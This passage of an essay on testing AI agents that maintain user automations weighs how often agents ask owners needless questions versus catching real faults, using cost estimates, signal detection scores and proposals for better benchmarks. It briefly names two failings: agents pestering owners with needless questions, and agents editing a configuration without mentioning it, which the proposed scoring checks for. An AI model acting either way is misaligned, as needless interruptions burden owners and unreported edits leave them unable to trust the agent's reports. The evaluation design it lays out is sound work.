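Whether A's extra questions are worth asking depends on the stakes. A catches 20 more faults than B and asks 450 more needless questions. With the earlier figures for the invoice rule, and assuming that questions delay nothing, a needless question costs $7: $2 for the interruption and $5 for the risk that the owner spoils a correct setting. A useful one costs $2. A's extra questions therefore cost

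450 × $7 + 20 × $2 = $3,190.

If asking gets 80% of faults fixed, the 20 extra faults that A finds prevent 16 losses. A is the better agent if the average loss from a fault is more than $3,190 / 16, or about $200. That makes A much better for faults like the nightly final notices, which cost $2,400 in a week, but B is better for faults like mislabelled newsletters, which waste $60 worth of time in a year. If only 10 of the 1,000 automations were faulty, the break-even loss would rise to about $2,170, and A would barely be worth using even for the invoice rule.

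This calculation assumes that owners read the 16th question as carefully as the first. The people in Cobb and colleagues' study had 26 rules each on average, so A would ask each owner about 16 questions and B about four. If A's owners grew careless and only 60% of the faults it asked about were fixed, while B's rate stayed at 80%, A would get 54 faults fixed and B would get 56, even though A caught more.

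However, the example probably exaggerates the number of needless questions. An agent that questions 60% of odd-looking automations won't question 60% of plain ones, such as muting a phone at night. If only 200 of the 900 sound automations look odd and the agents leave the rest alone, A asks 120 needless questions and B asks 20. A test therefore needs ordinary automations as well as faulty and odd ones to measure how often the agent will bother people.

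The developer doesn't have to accept either agent as it is, because instructions can make an agent quicker or slower to ask. The useful comparison is how well each agent tells faulty automations from sound ones, separately from how readily it speaks up. *AgentAbstain* measures this with a method from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(share of faulty cases questioned) − *z*(share of sound cases questioned),

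where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d*′ means that the agent distinguishes the two better. Agent A has a *d*′ of 1.03 and agent B has 1.81. The 17 models in *AgentAbstain* ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap between A and B is realistic.

If *d*′ stays the same when an agent becomes more or less willing to ask, the two agents could be adjusted like this:

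| Agent | Faulty automations questioned | Sound automations questioned |
|---|---|---|
| A, as tested | 90% | 60% |
| A, slower to ask | 40% | 10% |
| B, as tested | 70% | 10% |
| B, quicker to ask | 90% | 30% |

B is then the better choice whether the stakes are low or high. The developer can leave it as it is for newsletters. For payments and final notices, the developer can instruct it to ask more readily, and it will catch as many faults as A with half the needless questions. In practice, an instruction can't set a precise percentage, and it may change more than how readily an agent asks. The strict policy in *AgentAbstain* also improved discrimination in the two weaker models. Tests should still report the two rates separately, because a single combined score hides the choice the developer has to make.

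### What a sound test would need

No published test seems to examine agents on automations built by real non-experts, with owners who sometimes answer the agent's questions incorrectly. Existing tests do show how to build most parts of such a test.

The configurations should come from lay owners. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* offers a partial model for collecting them. The study logged three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent for two weeks and compared each person's first question with the one they ended up asking. In 176 cases, the final question contained something the first had left out, usually the scope, a technical term or a preference. A language model then removed the same kinds of information from other questions. Another model was right only 54% to 58% of the time when it tried to tell these artificial questions from the real ones.

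A company that hosts automations could similarly compare the first version a user saved with the one they finally kept. This would miss every mistake the owner never noticed, including the one in the invoice rule. To find those, researchers would have to run each automation on the owner's data, show the owner the dated results, and ask whether that was what they wanted. The answers would also identify the odd rules that people want, which a researcher could easily mislabel as faults.

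Owners in the test should be as unreliable as real ones. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague never makes mistakes, *XYEval*'s customer believes something false, and CAVE-Bench's manager blames the wrong thing. A real owner may do any of these in the same week, or take days to reply. Simulated owners could easily cover many combinations, but a smaller group of real people should answer the same questions, to check that someone who doesn't know what a trigger is can understand the agent's wording.

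The test should also repeat each run. *AgentAbstain* ran two models through its whole set three times. GPT-5.5's overall score moved by only 2.5 percentage points, but its result changed on 20% of the pairs, and Kimi K2.5's changed on 33%. For an automation, this inconsistency matters more than the average score. An agent that notices a problem on two nights out of three will confuse its owner, though it may still catch a repeated fault. Each run should also simulate two weeks instead of one night, because the invoice rule does nothing wrong on the first night.

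Finally, the score must depend on both what happened and what the agent said. A program should replay the fortnight and count which letters each person received, as CAVE-Bench does with its 60 connections. It should also compare the configuration before and after, to catch edits the agent didn't mention. A separate check of the messages would show whether the owner learned about the fault and, if so, whether that was before the second night's notices went out.
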